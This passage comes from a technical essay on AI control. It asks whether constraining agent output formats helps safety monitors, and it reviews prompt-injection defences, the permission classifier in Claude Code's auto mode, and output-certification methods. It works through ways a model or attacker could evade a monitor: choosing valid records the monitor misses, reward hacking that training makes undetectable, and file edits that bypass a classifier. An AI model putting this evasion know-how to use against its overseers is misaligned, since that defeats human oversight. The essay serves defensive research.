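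Retrying can also undo refusals. Suppose a model declines a harmful request in prose 90% of the time and writes a valid, harmful tool call the other 10%. If the system discards each refusal as invalid output and allows up to four attempts, the probability of a harmful call rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The retry loop should therefore treat a refusal as final. It should also keep discarded attempts for a monitor to read, since they may contain the clearest evidence of an attack.

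Sending unusual outputs to an expensive monitor interrupts the fewest harmless tasks, and it is the only one of these options that suits free-form reasoning. But an attacker still has an incentive to break the format if the expensive monitor catches a smaller share of attacks outside the format than the usual monitor catches inside it. In the example, an attacker who leaves the format gets caught 90% of the time instead of 95%. An attacker could also flood the system with malformed outputs to run up the bill. If the operator caps spending on the expensive monitor, the system should reject any unusual outputs beyond the cap, because letting them through would reward the attacker.

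The table assumes that the system always recognises an output outside the format, but it won't always do so for free-text fields. If a check detects only half of the unfamiliar strings and the usual monitor reads the rest, the two together stop 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% of the harmful outputs that use such strings. An attacker who learns which strings pass the check has a 60% chance of getting caught, the same as with the monitor alone.

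The treatment of malformed outputs also matters during training, because a model can learn to produce them if they earn a higher reward. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models to write reasoning from which a monitor can tell what they did. A correct detection scores 4 points, a miss or a false alarm scores -2, and a correct all-clear scores 0. If a malformed response scored 0, a model that expected to lose 2 points would do better by breaking the format. The method avoids this by excluding malformed responses from the reward calculations and the updates.

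Leaving malformed responses out of training removes the reward for breaking the format but doesn't discourage it, and any bad behaviour that appears only in those responses goes uncorrected. A penalty of more than 2 points would discourage the model from leaving the format. It would be safest to apply such a penalty only to the outer structure, such as the markers that separate reasoning from answer. Anwar and colleagues did something similar in their coding experiment by keeping a reward for separating the reasoning from the code. A penalty on the wording of the reasoning would be closer to the training that increased control in Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment.

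## Whether a capable model could exploit the freedom a format leaves

A model can evade a monitor while following the required format. If the schema allows many outputs and the monitor misclassifies a few of them, the model can write one of those few, and every validator and grammar engine will accept it. This is the main objection to relying on a format constraint when an attacker or the model itself may be choosing outputs to mislead the monitor.

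### Average accuracy and chosen outputs

Suppose an agent that handles invoices must fill in a record with three fields: an action (pay, hold, reject or ask a person), whether the invoice is urgent (yes or no), and a whole-number risk score from 0 to 100. The schema allows 4 × 2 × 101 = 808 different records.

A monitor reads each record and flags payments that look fraudulent. The risk scores in its training data were honest, so it learned to pass any payment with a score below 10. Its miss rate on the test data was 1%, because only 1% of the fraudulent payments scored that low and it caught the rest. A model could raise the miss rate to 100% by giving every fraudulent payment a score of 5, even though each record would be valid and resemble thousands of harmless records in the training data.

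In general, the miss rate is the sum of q(y)·m(y) over all records *y*, where q(y) is the share of harmful outputs that take the form *y*, and m(y) is 1 if the monitor misses that record and 0 if it catches it. The format limits which records are possible but doesn't determine q. A test estimates q from typical outputs, whereas a model that chooses its outputs deliberately sets q itself. The earlier invented example showed the same problem with harmful outputs placed outside the format, but a stricter decoder would not help here because these outputs already fit the format.

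The model needs some idea of what the monitor misses. In this example common sense is enough, because a low risk score looks safer. When the monitor's blind spots are less obvious, a model might find them by trial and error if the system reports each verdict and allows many attempts.

A narrow format lets the operator run all 808 possible records for an invoice through the monitor and see exactly which payments it would pass. Doing this for 1,000 sample invoices takes 808,000 checks, which is feasible with a small classifier and would quickly reveal the problem with low scores. The operator could then have separate software compute the risk score. A free-text field allows far too many possible strings to check this way.

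### Counting the freedom

Information theory measures this freedom in bits. A choice among *N* outputs carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so the 808 records carry just under 10. The limit holds however clever the model is. If *X* is what the model knows and *Y* is the record it writes, the information that *Y* carries about *X* is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N,

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the record before anyone reads it, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that would remain if one already knew *X*. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this bound to limit leaks. Ordinary software maps each message from the model to a value on a fixed list or to one extra value, presumably a rejection. With *D* values on the list, a message can then leak at most log₂(D + 1) bits, even if an attacker controls the prompt.

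For comparison, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to estimate that English carries 2.56 nats of information per token, or about 3.7 bits. At three to four characters per token, this is roughly 1 bit per character, in line with Claude Shannon's earlier estimate. A 1,000-character note therefore carries about 1,000 bits.

| Part of the output | Possible values | Bits |
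|---|---|---|
| One of four actions | 4 | 2 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Integer from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| The whole record | 808 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 characters of ordinary English | about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 characters of any kind from a standard keyboard | 95¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 6,570 |

The figure for ordinary English applies only if a monitor or some other check blocks strings that don't read like English. Without one, the figure in the last row applies to a free-text field.

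Most of the record's freedom is in the integer, and that freedom is limited only because the integer's range is. An integer of any length can encode any text. Anthropic's decoding engine can't enforce a range limit, so an operator who relies on this count needs a validator to check that the integer is within range.

The limit also applies to each record separately. An agent that writes 104 of these records has room for 1,000 bits, so limiting the total requires limiting the number of records. A schema doesn't restrict the order of tool calls, their timing or the length of network packets, and an observer can infer information from these. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that the guarantee for its secured agent, FIDES, doesn't cover such inferences.

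### Few bits, large effects

Limiting the number of bits in an output restricts how much it can convey, but not how much damage it can do. In the invoice example, a single bit separates paying a fraudulent invoice from holding it. If the invoice is for a million dollars, the other 8.7 bits add little to the possible damage.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. A covert channel leaks information through a part of a system that its designers never meant for communication. Analysts used to rate a channel's danger by its capacity in bits. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone is not enough and proposed adding a "small message criterion".

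Bit limits work better against harms that need a lot of information, such as the theft of a model's weights, which take up many gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief can't take more than that by any route. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, suggest setting the strictest limits on the most capable models. The strongest model would answer only yes-or-no questions, and a weaker model would ask them and write the reply to the user.

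They tested how useful such short answers are. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. (The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems.)

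Most of the improvement came from the questioning itself. On GSM8K, Haiku corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers with Opus's help and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On a set of Python problems, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4%. In 31% of the successful corrections, Opus had answered yes to every question. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which a deployed model could not. So Haiku usually learned little about a mathematics problem from ten bits, though ten bits would be more than enough to approve a payment.

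### Low-bandwidth oracles

The idea of making an AI safe by limiting its outputs is older than today's language-model agents. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper deliberately makes worst-case assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release brings it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, the oracle will give an answer that gets it released if it can.

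A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have checked in advance. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, but if the estimate is too high, a dangerous message could get through.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add two conditions that matter for agents. First, the oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, because otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Second, designers who split a question between two oracles must verify the first answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second. Suppose the longest message known to be safe is 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. The designers could ask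 one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

An agent that makes dozens of tool calls for one task usually violates both conditions. Its success depends on all the calls together, and often no one can tell whether an early call was right until later ones have run. A guard that judges each call separately could approve every step of a harmful sequence.

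An oracle's answer can also change the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy the shares and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle is then choosing the outcome instead of predicting it. An agent's tool calls raise the same problem, because they always affect the outcome.

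A list of tool calls also differs from a list of safe answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude every answer that might be dangerous, but a list of tool calls has to include actions, such as deleting files, that are right in some situations and harmful in others. A reader's comment on *Contest*, a 2019 call for questions to put to such oracles, describes a similar problem. If one of several plans would stop a dangerous AI that would otherwise give the oracle a high reward, the oracle will recommend a different plan. Even if people would accept every plan on the list, the oracle can still steer them to the wrong one.

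### Letting only typed values through

The best practical answer to the objection comes from defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. These defences restrict the permitted values so tightly that an instruction can't fit into them, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the privileged model refers to the email and the summary only by variable names, and the controller inserts the text when it displays the result. The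 one exception is when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can then check that the output is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant much more complicated to build and worse to use, and one mistake that lets text through would defeat it. Later designs rely more on his exception. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and returns only true or false. Text in a malicious file can then get that file marked as an invoice, but can't make the agent send out other files. In another example, an assistant sorts files into folders, and a malicious file can still end up in the wrong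 one. The paper discusses how each design makes an agent less useful but doesn't measure the loss.

FIDES applies the same idea by labeling each piece of data with its type and whether it comes from a trusted source. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean (true or false) to a choice from a list to a string. The operator can then set a rule that allows an untrusted Boolean to influence a consequential action, since it contributes at most 1 bit, but forbids an untrusted string from doing so.

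With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. On GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the harmless tasks in the four AgentDojo environments, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. These results provide little evidence about the value of limited types because the tested version did not use constrained decoding, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

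*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. In its design, the quarantined model can send the privileged model only integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans and choices from a list that the designer has checked. It can combine several of these in one record, but arrays must be short so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers. The quarantined model can also store text under a variable name, as in Willison's design. The design doesn't restrict what the privileged model can send to the quarantined model.

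They built three agents. A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. It uses the median of each score, so a single malicious review has little influence even if its scores are false. A calendar agent receives a list of proposed times chosen from fixed one-hour slots. A bug-fixing agent receives a record of where in the code the bug seems to be, instead of the bug report.

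| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a few numbers or time slots contain everything they need from the untrusted text. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the privileged model no longer being able to read the explanations in bug reports. They also had to try many versions of the record before finding one that worked this well.

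That record can carry far more information than the invoice record. It contains one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix, and a list of code regions, each with a file number, one of eight roles, and a first and last line. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines, a record with five regions can carry about 177 bits. The defence against injection still holds, because the receiving model treats a line number as a line number and doesn't search it for hidden text. But a receiver willing to decode a hidden message could get quite a long one. Typed fields therefore don't guarantee a narrow record, so an operator who is worried about two models colluding has to count the bits it can carry.

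The 0% figures also don't cover every kind of attack. For the bug-fixing agent, an attack counted as successful only if the agent created an unrelated file that the hidden instruction had asked for. A false bug report might instead lead the agent to "fix" correct code, which would not count as a success under this definition. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

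More importantly, these designs assume that the privileged model is on the user's side. They protect it from instructions in untrusted data, but they don't protect the user from a scheming model, meaning one that pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. The privileged model in the bug-fixing agent can run any shell command, so if it were scheming, limits on what it reads would not stop it from doing harm.

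To guard against a scheming model, the operator would have to put the typed boundary on that model's outputs and have trusted software or a weaker model act on them. This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle and the yes-or-no arrangement of Rinberg and colleagues. It would stop the model from smuggling out long messages or writing its own code, but the model could still choose a harmful option whenever one is available. The losses in the table come from restricting what a capable model reads, so they don't measure the loss from restricting what it writes.

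### Harm that depends on the conversation

A monitor can catch a wrong choice only if it has enough information about the situation to recognize the choice as wrong. A monitor that reads only the record may be unable to tell a correct "pay" from a fraudulent one, as with the branch deletions in the first section.

Cunningham and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with free text. Attackers could get a model to disguise an answer so that its meaning depended on the prompt. The output classifier in Anthropic's older system checked only the answer, which looked harmless by itself, and let it through. The newer exchange classifier also checks the conversation, which makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works.

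In tests with people trying to break the safeguards, the older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half as high, but the difference could be chance, since the older rate would have produced only about four failures in the second test. The time attackers needed is somewhat better evidence. Four attacks on the older system got detailed answers to all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

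Disguising answers also makes a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They warn that the loss varies and that attackers may find disguises that reduce capability less.

A format constraint leaves less room for disguised prose, and none if the schema has no free-text fields. But the shorter the record, the more its meaning depends on the conversation, and a model can pick the wrong action from a list without disguising anything or losing accuracy. The monitor therefore has to read the request, and perhaps the documents the agent has read. These are free text that the schema doesn't control, and changes in them can alter a monitor's verdicts even when the output stays the same, as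 She and colleagues found when they added Wikipedia passages. An operator who fixes the output format to keep a monitor in distribution may have to give up some of that benefit so that the monitor can recognise a harmful choice.

### Training against a monitor

If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, training can select permitted outputs that the monitor misses. This can happen without an attacker, and without the model having a goal of its own or any intention to deceive.

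Suppose a coding model can solve each problem honestly or cheat, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. At first it cheats 10% of the time, and the monitor catches 95% of the cheating. The developer gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and −1 for any output the monitor flags. Honest solutions pass about half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average. Cheating earns −1 if the monitor catches it and 1 if not.

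A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where a smaller β allows the model to change more. The best possible result gives each output *y* a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where p(y) is its original probability and r(y) its average reward. Treating all outputs of one kind as a single output gives these figures:

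| Training | Honest | Cheating, caught | Cheating, missed | Share of cheating missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Moderate (β = 0.2) | 93.7% | 0.005% | 6.3% | 99.9% |
| Strong (β = 0.1) | 54.8% | almost 0% | 45.2% | almost 100% |

Moderate training reduces total cheating from 10% to 6.3%, but it makes the monitor almost useless, because the monitor misses nearly all the cheating that remains. With stronger training, the model cheats almost half the time and the monitor hardly ever flags it. An operator who watched only the number of flags would think training had solved the problem.

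Training in this example makes missed cheating more common because it is rewarded, even if the model has no information that a monitor exists. A real model might instead learn to stop cheating, especially if honest solutions received as much reward as undetected cheating. In the example, raising the reward for honest work to 1 would keep the ratio of missed cheating to honest work the same as before training.

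A format constraint doesn't remove the training pressure toward cheating that the monitor misses, because such cheating can still fit the format. The constraint can, however, reduce the number of ways to cheat undetected. If the operator has tested every possible record in every kind of situation and the monitor missed no cheating, training has no undetected cheating to amplify. Such testing is conceivable for a small schema and a well-defined task, but not realistic for code or a free-text field.

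Developers can also select for outputs that the monitor misses, even if they don't train the model on the monitor's verdicts. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a schema and prompt and deploys the one with the fewest flags. Some versions may have fewer flags because they cause less harm, and others because they move the same harm into records that the monitor misses. The team can't distinguish these cases by counting flags, so it needs people to label a sample of the unflagged outputs from each version.

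A second monitor not used in training can give some warning of evasion, because it should keep flagging outputs about as often while the first monitor's flags disappear. Developers can conclude less from an absence of flags, since researchers have trained models to evade activation probes that the models had not seen in training. The risk may grow as models gain control over what they write, and based on CoT-Control scores, they seem to be gaining control over their reasoning. A developer who uses a monitor's verdicts in training should therefore measure its miss rate again on the trained model, using outputs that people have labelled independently of any monitor.

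## Changing the monitor or its input instead of the model's output

A format constraint is justified only if no less burdensome change would help the monitor as much. An operator could instead let the model write freely, then translate its output, show the monitor only part of it, or discard it if it looks unfamiliar. The monitor's developers could also train it on more formats. These alternatives avoid most of the format tax, but several of them rely on a parser or a second model that can make mistakes.

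### Exact translation

In the simplest case, the agent writes an action in any notation, and a parser turns it into the canonical form, a record with a tool name and arguments. The monitor judges the record, and the system runs the action if the monitor approves.

The forty-line parser that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used is exact because a program wrote every command by a reversible rule. If r(a) is the command that the program writes for record *a*, and p is the parser, then p(r(a)) = a for every record. When an agent writes its own commands, an operator needs the stronger condition that, for any command *s* the parser accepts, running *s* has the same effect as carrying out the record p(s). A loop over examples can test the first condition, but the stronger one depends on everything the shell might do with *s*.

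*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires that a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, run a command without approval only if it parses every character exactly as every supported shell would. The paper lists meeting this standard as an open problem, which its own harness doesn't solve. Difficult cases include commands whose names are stored in variables and wrappers that run their arguments as other commands.

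A parser can undo some of these disguises without running the command. *CARE* (2026) gives an example that keeps the parts of a deletion command in separate variables and joins them at the last moment. The system reduces this to the plain deletion command, then scores its structure, meaning, file path and resemblance to known attacks. The weighted score is 0.975, above the blocking threshold of 0.35. If a command can't be parsed and contains a high-risk word, the system blocks it by default.

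Even a good parser can miss what a command will do if the system then passes the original text to a shell, because the shell parses the text again and may interpret it differently. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight production coding agents and found that all their checkers approved some commands whose real effects broke the policy.

Li's own system, ShellPlan, closes the gap by running the translation instead of the original. It accepts only part of the Bash shell language and compiles each command into a typed plan that lists the programs to run and their arguments. It checks the arguments against a list of permitted uses, then starts the programs without a shell. If the translation is wrong, the agent may get an unexpected result, but the system still runs only the plan it checked.

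ShellPlan refers any command outside its subset of the language to a person, so it acts as a format constraint applied after the model has written the command. In a benchmark with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none with ShellPlan. The models completed 93 of 100 harmless tasks without a gate and 74 with ShellPlan. With ShellPlan, the six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks and the four smaller models completed only 18 of 40, so strong models seem to adapt to the constraint more often than weak ones.

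A canonical form can also cover agents built on different software. *AIRGuard* (2026) reduces each tool call to a capability from a fixed list, a target, an expected effect, and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose the action. A lookup table can supply the capability by matching tool names. Deciding which email or web page led to an action takes judgment, so this part of the record can be wrong even if the parser is perfect.

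### Translation by another model

No parser can recover a canonical form from ordinary prose, so the operator needs a language model to translate it. The best-documented example is a guardrail that rewrites the structure of prompts rather than outputs. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) built it for models whose safety training works better on plain English than on unusual arrangements of text and images.

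1. A model rewrites the user's prompt as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The chatbot receives the rewritten prompt.
3. If the chatbot refuses, the user gets the refusal.
4. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original prompt.

The chatbot's tendency to refuse therefore serves as the monitor, and the rewrite puts the request in a form suited to that monitor. The final answer comes from the original prompt, so a clumsy rewrite doesn't make the answer worse.

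They tested the guardrail with GPT-4o as both the rewriter and the chatbot, and compared it with Nvidia's widely used NeMo Guardrails. The harmful prompts were in the two forms that had worked best against GPT-4o.

| System | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with structure rewriting | 6% | 17% |
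| The rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The full system stopped more attacks than the rewriting check alone because the chatbot could still refuse the original prompt in step 4. A harmful request had to get past the chatbot in both its original and rewritten forms, but a harmless request could also be refused in either form. These results come from one model, two kinds of attack and only 90 harmless instructions, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work elsewhere.

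Using such a translator on outputs is riskier, because the monitor would check one text while the user or a tool receives another. The hypothetical monitor from the first section catches 95% of harmful outputs inside the format and 60% outside it. If the translator preserves the harmful meaning in a share *t* of cases and loses it completely in the rest, the monitor catches 0.95·*t* of the harmful outputs, which beats 60% only if *t* is above about 63%. A competent translator should easily exceed that when the drift is accidental. But an attacker would look for text that the translator mistranslates and the recipient understands. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the model it protects, which removes one source of such errors but makes the check more expensive.

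### Choosing what the monitor reads

An operator can also remove the parts of an agent's output that make a monitor's job harder. Anthropic does this in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code. The agent used to ask the user before most commands and file changes, but users accepted 93% of these requests, often without paying much attention. In auto mode, Anthropic sorts the agent's actions as follows:

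1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that match the user's narrow permission rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. File edits inside the project also run immediately, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the two-stage classifier that the first section described.

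This classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's prose nor instructions planted in tool results can influence it. Anthropic also removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never reads the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

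When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its choices. Showing only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly requested.

The tool calls are still free text, so Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action does, however the agent has written it. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. This amounts to translation by a model, but it happens as part of reaching the verdict, so nobody can inspect the translation separately. An agent could also still address the classifier in a code comment.

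Selecting messages by role works only if the roles are reliable. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the subagent does appears authorised. Anthropic runs the classifier when the agent hands over the task, while the task can still be identified as the agent's own choice, and again when the subagent returns its results.

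OpenAI chose different inputs for the monitor of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reviewer that takes over approvals when the agent requests to act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically sees the user's messages, tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier could not, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

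### How well auto mode works

The false-positive rate of 0.4% and the miss rate of 17% given earlier are Anthropic's figures from March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% is based on only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

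In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier sometimes treated such a request as approval. A stricter output format would not have prevented these mistakes, because the classifier identified the action correctly.

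In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests they wrote so that the scope was easy to misjudge, such as cancelling a user's old jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model compared each with a list of the targets the user had authorised.

| Actions | Number | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
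|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Read by the classifier | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 93 | 100% | 0% |

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because the test deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The file edits matter more for the question of format. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed them. This had the same effect, but the classifier never received the action because it was a file edit rather than a shell command. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions on those tasks. The agent wasn't trying to evade anything, but the change of format bypassed the monitor altogether, whereas it might only have made another monitor less accurate.

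In August 2026, before making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, Anthropic published four further tests.

The first was an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's requests. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers became less careful as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% early on and 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have taken more care if their own files had been at risk. The dangers were also obvious, so the 11% that auto mode missed is little evidence of how often it would miss subtle ones.

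Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

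For the third test, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Because this information comes from ordinary software rather than the agent's own account, Anthropic could restore some of the context it had removed without again giving the agent a way to persuade the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

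The firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the classifier had almost nothing to stop, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode or any other safeguard. OpenAI's reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Because the underlying models differ so much, these figures can't show which company chose the better input for its monitor.

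Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation and prefers to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack that was not among the 72 scenarios and succeeded in most of a handful of runs.

Auto mode has changed since these tests. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, and the classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Code blocks an action if the Anthropic server reviewing it returns no verdict.

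### Rejecting outputs that look unfamiliar

A grammar checks whether an output has the right format. An operator could instead check whether the output is statistically similar to familiar text, which would also cover the contents of free-text fields. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, called VALID, for keeping chatbots on topic.

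VALID adds a small guide model, trained only on text from the permitted domain. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model writes the output *y* after the prompt *x*. Let G(y) be the probability that the guide gives to the same output without seeing the prompt. The system samples an output of *N* tokens from the main model and accepts it if

log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ k·N,

where the operator chooses *k*. Otherwise the system samples again, up to *T* times in total, and then declines to answer. The test rejects outputs that the main model finds much more likely than the guide does. The threshold grows with *N* because even a small difference per token adds up over a long output.

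The method comes with a guarantee. If M(y | x) is the probability that the whole system returns *y*, then for every prompt,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(k·N) · T · G(y).

In a single attempt, the main model writes *y* with probability L(y | x). If *y* passes the test, this probability is at most 2^(k·N)·G(y), and if *y* fails, the system never returns it. Allowing *T* attempts multiplies this limit by at most *T*. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't write a prompt that breaks it.

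In one of Emde and colleagues' examples, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic output and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The log ratio is then 1 per token on topic and about 3.3 off topic, so a threshold of *k* = 2 separates them. With one attempt, the chance of any particular ten-token off-topic output is at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model more likely to write that output, the ratio rises further above the threshold.

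A limit can be tiny simply because any particular long text is improbable. In the same example, even a ten-token on-topic output has a limit of about 10⁻⁷. A fairer measure is how far VALID lowers the probability of an off-topic answer. In a medical question-answering system built on Llama 3 8B, with a guide of 184 million parameters, the median limit was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the main model's own probability of writing the same answer after an ordinary prompt. At the threshold used for this result, the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers.

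Stricter limits make the system reject more correct answers. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the main model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when the operator required a limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in the test set, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee also applies to each output separately. Suppose a harmful message has a trillion possible wordings, each with a probability limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The limits add up to 100, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits over all forbidden outputs, so they certify the worst case in a finite sample.

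Familiar text can also be wrong for the situation. The guide's input doesn't include the prompt, so it could accept a tax chatbot's answer of "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower. A false medical claim may look as familiar as a true one. In the earlier invoice example, a fraudulent payment with a risk score of 5 looks like thousands of honest payments, so a guide trained on such records would accept it.

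These faults are serious in a safety check that works alone, but less serious in a filter placed before a monitor. An operator could train the guide on the same outputs as the monitor, so that the monitor receives only text similar to its training data and has to decide only whether that text is harmful. Emde and colleagues did not test this combination. The test averages over the output, which is probably a weakness. If 90 familiar tokens score 1 each and ten unfamiliar ones score 3.3, the average is 1.23, and with a threshold of 2 the test would accept the whole output. Testing each free-text field separately would make it harder to hide a few dangerous words this way.

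### Training on more formats

Developers can also leave the agent's output as it is and widen the monitor's training data. The evidence from earlier sections is encouraging but limited. In ToolRosetta, StepGuard was the only specialised guard whose error rates barely changed, and its training data probably included harmless shell commands. A probe trained on data in which format did not predict the label stopped classifying text as an evaluation just because it was laid out like a benchmark.

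Labels are the main expense, because the training data need harmful and harmless examples in every format. For tool calls, Demirkiran and Ernstberger's rewriting program could supply the labels, because each rewritten step keeps its original one. Their 6,764 rewritable steps would give 20,292 labelled examples in three notations. They used the program only to test guards, and nobody has reported the effect of training on its output. Such training would at least weaken any tendency to treat shell commands as suspicious in themselves, but it would not teach a guard about loops, downloads and other things that have no JSON equivalent.

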